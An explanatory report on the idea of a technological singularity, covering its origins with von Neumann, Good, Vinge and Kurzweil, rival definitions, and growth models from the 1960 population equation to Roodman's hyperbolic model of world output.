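# The technological singularity: what the term means, whether it needs AI, and whether its threshold keeps moving

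## Where the word comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technical progress becomes so strongly self-reinforcing that no one can predict or control how human affairs change. In the best-known versions, the change begins when people create an intelligence greater than their own, usually a machine. The mathematician John von Neumann, the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to give the idea its present form, though they did not all have the same event in mind.

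### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value. An example is 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed date, here year 100. The function equals 0.01 in year 0, 0.1 in year 90, 1 in year 99 and 10 in year 99.9. The first tenfold rise takes 90 years, the second takes 9, and the third takes about eleven months. The function passes every number, however large, before year 100. At year 100, the formula becomes 1 divided by 0, which has no answer.

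Growth that runs to infinity at a finite date is hyperbolic. Exponential growth is always finite at any given date. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a century, but it still has a definite value in year 100 and in every year after that. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name of the Singularity to this mathematical picture, with the rate of progress as the function that goes to infinity.

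The other image comes from physics. When enough matter collapses into a small enough space, it forms a black hole, from which not even light escapes. Physicists call the black hole's boundary the event horizon and the point of extreme density at its centre a singularity. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, explains the term by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would break down at the singularity.

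People who talk about the singularity easily switch between the mathematical image of a quantity that grows without limit and the image of an event horizon, beyond which an outsider cannot see. Nothing at the horizon itself has to be infinite.

### Von Neumann's conversation

Von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote his obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Describing von Neumann's talk among friends, Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

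That is one sentence of reported speech. Ulam did not date the conversation, put quotation marks around the words, or say which of the two men came up with the phrase. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, apologising that he had written it in haste. The draft already contained the sentence, and Oppenheimer replied ten days later that he would not change a word. So no editor added the phrase, but the attribution still depends on one friend's memory. Later writers have been less careful than Ulam. Vinge wrote that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann, and by 2005 Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann was "quoted as saying" it.

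"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, and both men knew it. Near an essential singularity, a function swings so wildly that it comes as close as one likes to every possible value, whereas 1/(T − t) simply climbs as t approaches T. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, he was picturing a history that turns erratic rather than a curve that goes straight up. Ulam's sentence does not make clear whether von Neumann meant it that way.

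In describing the conversation, Ulam mentioned technology and the mode of human life but not thinking machines, although elsewhere in the same obituary he described von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system. On Ulam's account, von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress that keeps getting faster.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1964) proposed a mechanism for the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He first presented it in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished the text in May 1964, and published it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an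 "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

From this he drew his most famous conclusion, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Good left out this condition when he repeated the claim in his conclusions, where he also guessed that the machine would probably be built within the twentieth century.

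Good knew that B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in August 1962 that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary human ability would not be worth the cost. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

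Good also tried, half in fun, to estimate the monetary value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the machine might help the human race survive indefinitely or make it redundant.

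### Vinge and the black hole

Vinge, who worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, combined the word with the mechanism. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces a 2001 interview in which he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

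In *Omni* he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This bothered him partly as a writer, because a novelist cannot write convincingly about characters far cleverer than any reader or writer. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead therefore needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back and keep the world intelligible. He tried a different solution in three stories from the mid-1980s, later collected as *Across Realtime*. Their characters spend a stretch of time cut off from the world and return to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared.

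Vinge (1993) gave the fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a March lecture for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He quoted Ulam's sentence and Good's definition and criticized both. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter.

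Vinge thought von Neumann had used the right word for the wrong event, since von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In the 2001 interview, he agreed with von Neumann that the future would become unknowable, but he thought this would happen because technology creates something smarter than human beings.

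Vinge complained that Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not followed the idea to its worst consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge also made the term less dependent on machines. His 1993 lecture names four routes to superhuman intelligence, only one of which is a computer that thinks by itself. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he defined the term again, writing that we may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Events after that, he said, are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

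### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) built on the ideas about accelerating technology in his earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). A sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, followed in June 2024 and kept his earlier predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, available online from The Kurzweil Library, defines the Singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil attributes this to the "law of accelerating returns", his claim that evolution and technology speed up exponentially. He claimed von Neumann as a forerunner and took von Neumann's remark to mean that progress is exponential, though Ulam,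 who reported the remark, wrote only "ever accelerating".

An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates in the middle of this century "will still be finite", but so extreme that history will seem to rupture, at least to people who have not enhanced their own minds. The writer Kevin Kelly pressed him on the point in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor had never been a point of infinity. He meant a black hole's event horizon, past which it is difficult but not impossible to see from outside. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole, and he argued that people can likewise make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. Vinge's comparison to a flatworm trying to understand opera leaves no room for such statements.

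Kurzweil also differs from Good in expecting people to merge with their technology until no distinction between human and machine remains, whereas Good imagined machines that leave people behind. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 this merger will multiply "our effective intelligence a billion fold".

### The working vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Researchers disagree about which people the machine has to match and how much of their work it has to do.

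A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds, whatever it is made of. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be one, and so would a sufficiently altered human being. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is different in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

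Recursive self-improvement is repeated improvement in which the thing being improved also does the improving. An engineer who uses this year's computers to design next year's is part of the way there, but the engineer doesn't improve along with the computers. Good described two forms, in which a machine either builds a better successor or upgrades itself piece by piece. He brought up the second in reply to a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Both forms need a designer that can produce a designer better than itself. The intelligence threshold is the level of ability at which this becomes possible.

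Intelligence amplification means raising human ability through tools, interfaces, organisation or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. The use of the term in contrast with AI comes from Vinge, who read it broadly and counted every improvement in people's access to information as some increase over natural intelligence. He guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Good had earlier expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines working closely together until an ultraintelligent machine existed. He also recalled the mathematician M. H. A. Newman's suggestion, from 1946, that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper".

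### One word for several claims

People dispute the singularity partly because the word names several claims, and each can be true without the others. Accelerating change is the claim that technology as a whole speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The prediction horizon is the claim that people today cannot foresee events beyond some point, because minds greater than ours will shape them. The intelligence explosion is Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Technology could go on accelerating for a century without producing a superhuman intelligence. That would fit von Neumann's remark but would not be a singularity by Vinge's definition. A superhuman mind could make the future unpredictable and still be unable to design its own successor. Good's explosion could run for some time inside a single laboratory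 before the rest of technology moved any faster.

The confusion began early. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by M. Stiegler, published six years after the *Omni* piece, in which a character explains the Singularity and credits the idea to Vinge, misnaming him "Vernor and Vinge". The character says it will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, and doesn't mention a mind greater than ours.

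## Three meanings of "singularity" and how they conflict

In the short essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted the uses of the word into Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The Event Horizon is Vinge's idea, which this report calls the prediction horizon. Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other, and he was annoyed that people mixed them into what he called "Singularity paste".

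### What each school claims

The core claim of accelerating change is that technology feeds on itself, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and that anyone can extend them to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil is the main author of this view. A long slowdown across technology as a whole would count against the core claim, but a stall in one industry would not. The strong claim is easier to refute because it fails if the curves bend or if major technologies arrive decades before or after their forecast dates.

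The core claim of the prediction horizon is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and create a future different in kind from the present. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. In Yudkowsky's example, you can know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will move only if you play chess as well as it does.

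A single informative forecast about a world run by superhuman minds would refute the strong claim if it were made before they arrived and proved correct. The core claim would fail if such minds arrived and life went on much as people had expected. Neither claim can be tested until then. Vinge did describe signs that superhuman intelligence was not coming. He wrote in 1993 that computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s if engineers could not automate the design work. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, added failing software projects and weak demand for faster hardware. These signs bear on whether superhuman intelligence will arrive, but not on whether anyone could predict what life would be like afterward.

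Vinge also wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But after debating the idea with him, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge's opinions about timing and speed were not part of his concept. If no superhuman mind exists by 2031, Vinge's forecast will have been wrong, but that won't affect his definition.

The core claim of the intelligence explosion extends Good's argument from machines to any technology that improves intelligence. For example, people made smarter by brain–computer interfaces would probably use that intelligence to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 1.1, a single improvement leads to about 117 new ones in the fiftieth round. If it is 0.9, the process dies out, with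 a total of only ten improvements including the first.

Good is the main advocate here, and Yudkowsky lists himself as another. The strong claim would fail if machines did most of the work of designing their successors and each generation still brought smaller gains than the last. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes cases where machines have to improve software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the quickest because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

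### Where the strong claims collide

Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to show that the strong claim of accelerating change contradicts the other two. In his example, someone extends the law to forecast the computers of 2099 but also expects machines to be cleverer than people well before then. If the prediction horizon is absolute, nobody can say what those machines will build. If there is an intelligence explosion, machines will design chips at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and a trend measured when people designed the chips will no longer apply.

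Kurzweil faces the same difficulty when he describes life after 2045. He avoids it only by treating the horizon as hard, rather than impossible, to see past.

Kurzweil's smooth curve is also hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing. If computing power doubles every two years both before and after machines take over the design work, the better designers have made no visible difference. Under Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", however, each technology grows exponentially until its method is exhausted, and then another method takes over. Superhuman designers could be the next method, needed just to keep the old curve going. He also thinks the growth rate rises, which would let the curve steepen. But if anyone could predict that steepening from past growth, it would not depend on the arrival of a particular machine, whereas Good's explosion does.

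Yudkowsky gave no example of how the intelligence explosion conflicts with Vinge's prediction horizon, but the claim that superhuman minds will quickly design still cleverer ones is a forecast about what lies beyond that horizon. Vinge himself made this forecast in 1993, when he wrote that progress would probably involve creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

### Finer and wider definitions

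Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) identified nine meanings in the literature. Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that three groups stand out: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing these three groups in 1998, nine years before Yudkowsky's essay.

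Bostrom had done so in a debate about Vinge's idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Eight of the contributors later reprinted their comments under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

Some of Sandberg's nine meanings separate ideas that the three schools treat as one. In self-improving technology, better tools speed up the making of better tools without anyone having to become more intelligent. Sandberg also separates the emergence of superintelligence from the intelligence explosion, since a superhuman mind would not necessarily start a runaway increase in intelligence.

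His other four meanings are less common. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a world in which posthumans succeed humanity. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection increases payoffs but reduces stability, until there is a crisis. At an inflexion point, progress is at its fastest and begins to slow down. Yudkowsky had already rejected this definition because it came with no argument for why anyone should care about that moment. Infinite progress means that the rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date, which Sandberg says few if any people find plausible.

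Sandberg's distinctions affect which evidence is relevant. Graphs of past growth can support or weaken the claim of accelerating change, because that claim is about a process already under way. Sandberg thought that such graphs could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A straight line up to this year is compatible with runaway growth starting next year or never starting.

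He added that a singularity could be local or global, and fast or slow. Vinge's 2005 slides distinguish between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff.

Other writers have looked for one definition that covers every meaning. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. This covers both superhuman machines and human enhancement, but it would also cover a nuclear war. Eden later proposed a narrower definition on the book's website, which requires superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. *Against the singularity hypothesis*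 draws a more flexible scheme from the 2012 chapter, in which a singularity hypothesis is a claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and cause a discontinuity in human history. The quantity could be intelligence or economic output.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* uses a stricter definition, which requires an unprecedented discontinuity, AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than people, a transition of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. If superhuman machines took twelve years to transform the world, that would not qualify. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) notes that people use the word loosely for rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

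### Four imagined worlds

Four invented cases show how far apart these definitions are.

In one world, machines can do all human intellectual work exactly as well as people, but the economy keeps growing at its usual annual rate. In another, brain emulations (computer models of particular brains) multiply by the billion and the economy doubles every few months, but no emulation is smarter or faster than an ordinary person. A third world contains one superintelligence whose only goal is to do pure mathematics, and it leaves everything else alone. In a fourth, war or molecular nanotechnology (building objects molecule by molecule) makes the next ten years impossible to forecast, but humans are still the most intelligent beings.

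| World | Accelerating change | Prediction horizon | Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines, steady growth | Only if steady exponential growth counts | No | No | No |
| Explosive growth, no mind above human level | Yes | For Sandberg, possibly; for Vinge, no | No | No |
| One superintelligence that changes little | No | No | No | Yes |
| No forecasts, because of war or nanotechnology | Nanotechnology, perhaps; war, no | The effect without Vinge's cause | No | No |

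The world with steady growth is a problem for the definition of singularity as accelerating change. Sandberg's version accepts exponential growth, and an economy that grows by 3 per cent every year grows exponentially, so this world qualifies even though its growth rate never rises. Such a world may also be hard to bring about. Sandberg concluded from several economic models that very rapid growth is likely once minds become cheap to copy. In one of Hanson's models, machine intelligence makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast. Human-level machines could leave growth unchanged only if something held them back, for example if each one cost as much to run as a person's salary.

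The emulations have to run at ordinary speed, because Vinge counted a much faster human mind as weakly superhuman. The second world then has the full economic upheaval of a singularity but no mind greater than a human one, so Vinge would have to say it isn't a singularity. He would find this harder to defend if a billion ordinary minds working together counted as one superhuman mind.

The example of the lone mathematician separates two parts of Vinge's concept, superhuman intelligence and an unpredictable future. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and it exists in this world, but people there can forecast next year's elections and harvests as well as they do now. Bostrom had asked Vinge a similar question, whether the arrival of superintelligence in a still-predictable future would mean that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature.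 Bostrom considered the question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

The case is more plausible than it looks. In the same debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's affairs, giving the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. The philosopher Max More expected a surge rather than a singularity, because he thought even an ambitious superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

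In the last world, people cannot predict the future, but a greater mind is not the cause. In his 2005 slides, Vinge treats catastrophe as one way the Singularity might fail to happen. None of the four worlds meets Eden's later definition, because none combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

### What the prediction horizon hides, and from whom

The Deep Blue example does not establish the strong claim. A weak player who cannot predict the machine's moves can still predict with great confidence that it will win. People can likewise predict some things about a superhuman mind without being able to reproduce its thinking.

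Nielsen argued that prediction requires only grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others, not certainty. Physics already provides such grounds, because even a superintelligence probably cannot send signals faster than light. Bostrom tentatively predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also saw a practical problem with the strong claim, because if nobody can know anything about the world after the event, nobody has a reason to steer towards one version of it over another. Finney (1998), in a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's idea, suggested that people might be like ants, which can predict some aspects of human behaviour.

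Hanson attacked the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem to lack abstract thought. Human beings can reason about minds in general, including minds more capable than their own, so the gap between us and those minds need not resemble the gap between goldfish and us. A defender of Vinge can answer that a creature missing an entire kind of thought would have no way of noticing. That is possible, but it gives no reason to believe that such a kind of thought exists.

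During the debate, Hanson reported that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. About a week later, Vinge restated his position in weaker terms: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The objections to absolute unpredictability do not apply to this claim. It is also much harder to test because, as Sandberg remarks, experts are already poor at long-term forecasting. A test would have to show that forecasts had become worse and that superhuman minds were the reason.

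By 2005 Vinge was using the phrase "intrinsically less knowable/predictable". "Intrinsically" implies that the unpredictability is a feature of the event, but other parts of his talk make it depend on the observer. He recommended intelligence amplification partly because it might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. For those who kept up, the horizon would be further away or absent. *The disconnection thesis* (2012) attributes to Vinge the view that the event would transform life in ways "unaugmented humans" are not equipped to envisage, which leaves open what augmented humans could envisage.

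Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 debate, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and allows different people to reach the horizon at different times. He thought most people had already reached it, since nobody had a good model of where technology and society were heading.

A model by Kay Hamacher, which Sandberg describes, shows that a horizon can depend on both the world and the forecaster. The model involves no superhuman mind, and supply and demand repeatedly reset the price of a product. For some settings the process is chaotic, so a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error doubles every year and a forecast becomes useless once it is 64 per cent out, a forecaster who starts with an error of 1 per cent can see six years ahead, and one who starts with half a per cent can see seven. In general, if errors grow as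 e^(λt), the horizon is ln(Δ/δ)/λ years away, where δ is the starting error and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept. The growth rate λ is a property of the market, while δ depends on the forecaster's instruments and Δ on the forecaster's needs.

Even the suddenness of the event may depend partly on the observer. Sandberg turned a sketch of Yudkowsky's into a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences far below it, so Sandberg let apparent intelligence grow as e^(a+bt). If a = 0 and b = 1, apparent intelligence rises by about 1.7 in the first year and by nearly 14,000 in the tenth, though the machine improves by the same amount in both. People would see almost no progress for years and then an apparent leap. Sandberg quotes Vinge, who answered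 "Yes, but only briefly" to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

Being unable to predict a mind is also different from being unable to understand its life. David Roden (2011), a philosopher at the Open University, considers how posthuman lives might be impossible for humans to understand, or to evaluate by human standards, for instance because posthumans have very different experiences. Bostrom allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but he still thought people could predict much of what posthumans did.

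### Whether any radical change should count

If "singularity" means a great break in history, several have already happened. Hanson has described the economy as a sequence of growth modes, based on hunting, farming and industry, with rapid shifts between them. Sandberg counts those shifts as past singularities in the sense of phase transitions. Eric Chaisson, in an essay for *Singularity Hypotheses*, goes back to the big bang and concludes that the coming singularity is "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones.

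Vinge disagreed. In his 2005 slides, he compared the Singularity with printing, agriculture and fire, then suggested that the closest analogy may be the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. Bostrom made a similar distinction when he discussed nanotechnology. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to make progress very fast by today's standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because designing complex machines would still take years.

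The narrow use has the better argument. A farmer in 1700 could not have predicted the railway, but an engineer from 1900 could have explained it to him in an afternoon, because both had the same kind of mind. Vinge expects a horizon because the minds that come after it might not be the same kind as ours. The wide use drops that reason, but it gives researchers some history to study. They can check how wrong people's expectations were before industrialisation, whereas no one was making forecasts before humankind appeared.

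## Does technology as a whole accelerate without limit?

Accelerating change is the only one of the three meanings that historical data can test. Kurzweil made the best-known case for it in a 2001 essay and developed it further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage provides the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers arrive sooner. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on improving them. Better tools alone would produce exponential growth, but rising spending also increases the growth rate, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

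Kurzweil's model has two main quantities, computing power per dollar (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. That gives dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows as e^(gt), the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W, and its solution is a double exponential, with one exponential inside another. The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong because it has t² in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise linearly. But the curve Kurzweil fitted to his data is a true double exponential.

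Those data are the speeds of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, per $1,000 in constant dollars. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His formula is:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. The result is finite for every year.

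Kurzweil knew that no single method of building computers improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth method since the 1890 US census and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on new methods replacing old ones, which by his count had happened four times in one industry, computing. Each new method also has to arrive on time and bring a large enough improvement. If every method multiplies performance by 1,000 over 20 years, performance doubles about every two years. If the next method takes 40 years to deliver the same improvement, the doubling time becomes about four years, and the chain of S-curves is no longer exponential.

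Kurzweil has less evidence for technology as a whole than for computing. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At a steady doubling, the twenty-first century would see roughly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he expects the acceleration itself to speed up. But progress in general has no agreed unit. Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes of method, and deciding what qualifies as one takes judgment.

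In the 2005 book he tried to avoid making that decision himself by collecting fifteen lists of major events in the history of life and technology, from sources that included Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He then plotted the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly along a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years.

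### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether growth of this kind has a limit in time depends on how strongly it responds to size. Let x be the size of something whose growth depends on how large it already is, such as a stock of knowledge. If it grows in proportion to its size, then dx/dt = kx, and x grows exponentially. With x = 1 at the start and k = 0.02, it grows by about 2 per cent a year and doubles about every 35 years, for ever.

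If a larger x also makes each unit of x more productive, so that dx/dt = kx², growth starts at the same 2 per cent but rises to 4 per cent when x reaches 2 and 8 per cent when x reaches 4. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls at a constant rate, following the line 1 − 0.02t. It reaches zero in year 50, so x grows without limit as that year approaches.

| Year | x if dx/dt = kx | x if dx/dt = kx² |
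|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

More generally, dx/dt = kxᵖ reaches infinity at a finite date whenever p is greater than 1. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, that takes 500 years. When p is less than 1, x keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. Since p measures how strongly knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, even a slight change from that value leads to a very different long-run outcome. Kurzweil's double exponential avoids infinity because spending in his model rises with time, not with x.

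An exponential curve has no "knee," or point where it turns sharply upward, although people often say that technology has reached one. Where the curve seems to bend depends on where the graph stops. If something doubles every year, a ten-year graph of it seems to bend around year 7, while a twenty-year graph seems to bend at about year 17 and shows year 7 on the flat part.

Kurzweil makes a similar mistake with the story of the inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and twice as many on each square after that. Computing had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings by 2001, so he placed it at the start of the second half of the board, where the emperor's trouble begins. But technology has no fixed number of doublings, so it has no halfway point. A particular level of computing could still matter for another reason, for example if a machine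 needs that much to match a brain, but nobody could infer that from the growth curve alone.

A hyperbola does have a special date. In 1960, three researchers calculated one for the human race.

### The population equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published their calculation in *Science*. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle, but they suggested that people are different because people communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got:

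N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the kx² case. The formula matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent, and it predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect this to happen. He and his colleagues wanted a way to hold the population steady, which they thought would mean families with just over two children.

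The equation predicted world population well for decades. A list of publications kept by Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994, halfway to the date.

By then the equation had already failed, but the total population did not yet show it. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The equation requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left before doomsday, which is 1.7 per cent in 1968, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Because population grew faster than required in the 1960s, the total stayed close to the curve long after the growth rate began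 to fall. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the visible departure from the curve to around 2000. Five weeks before doomsday, the equation gives about 1.8 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

Roodman points out that women in most of the world are having fewer children while material living standards rise. People gained the means to support larger families but chose smaller ones. The equation assumed that a more capable population would always use its capability to support more people, and nothing in two thousand years of data suggested that this would stop. *End of the world in 2026?* instead blames the model's omission of finite resources. That is a reasonable objection to any curve that goes to infinity, but a shortage of resources is not what slowed population growth.

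### Roodman's model of world output

More capability could still lead to further gains through money instead of births, because a richer world can pay for more research, which makes it richer. David Roodman tested this for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, using estimates of the world's annual economic output. His estimates rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

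A hyperbolic curve fits this series much better than an exponential one. Roodman then added randomness, so that his simulated histories could include setbacks like the Black Death, and ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The model gives only a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable. He says in a footnote that this probability assumes the model has the right form, so it is not a reliable forecast.

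He explains the explosion with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and better technology doubles it again, so output is 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which adds 4 units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. One more round gives 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

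Standard growth theory rules out this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's model, technology improves at a fixed rate, perhaps 1 per cent a year, however rich the world becomes. Roodman finds that implausible because richer societies invest more in research. Solow distinguished between a quantity that eventually passes any bound and one that does so by a fixed date.

Roodman's model also fits the last two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions when he fitted it only to data from before each date, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts. He concludes that history tends toward instability, but he doesn't predict an explosion in 2047. New inventions take time to spread, which rules out literally infinite output. When he added natural resources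 that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. If another explosion comes, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

### S-curves and the choice of milestones

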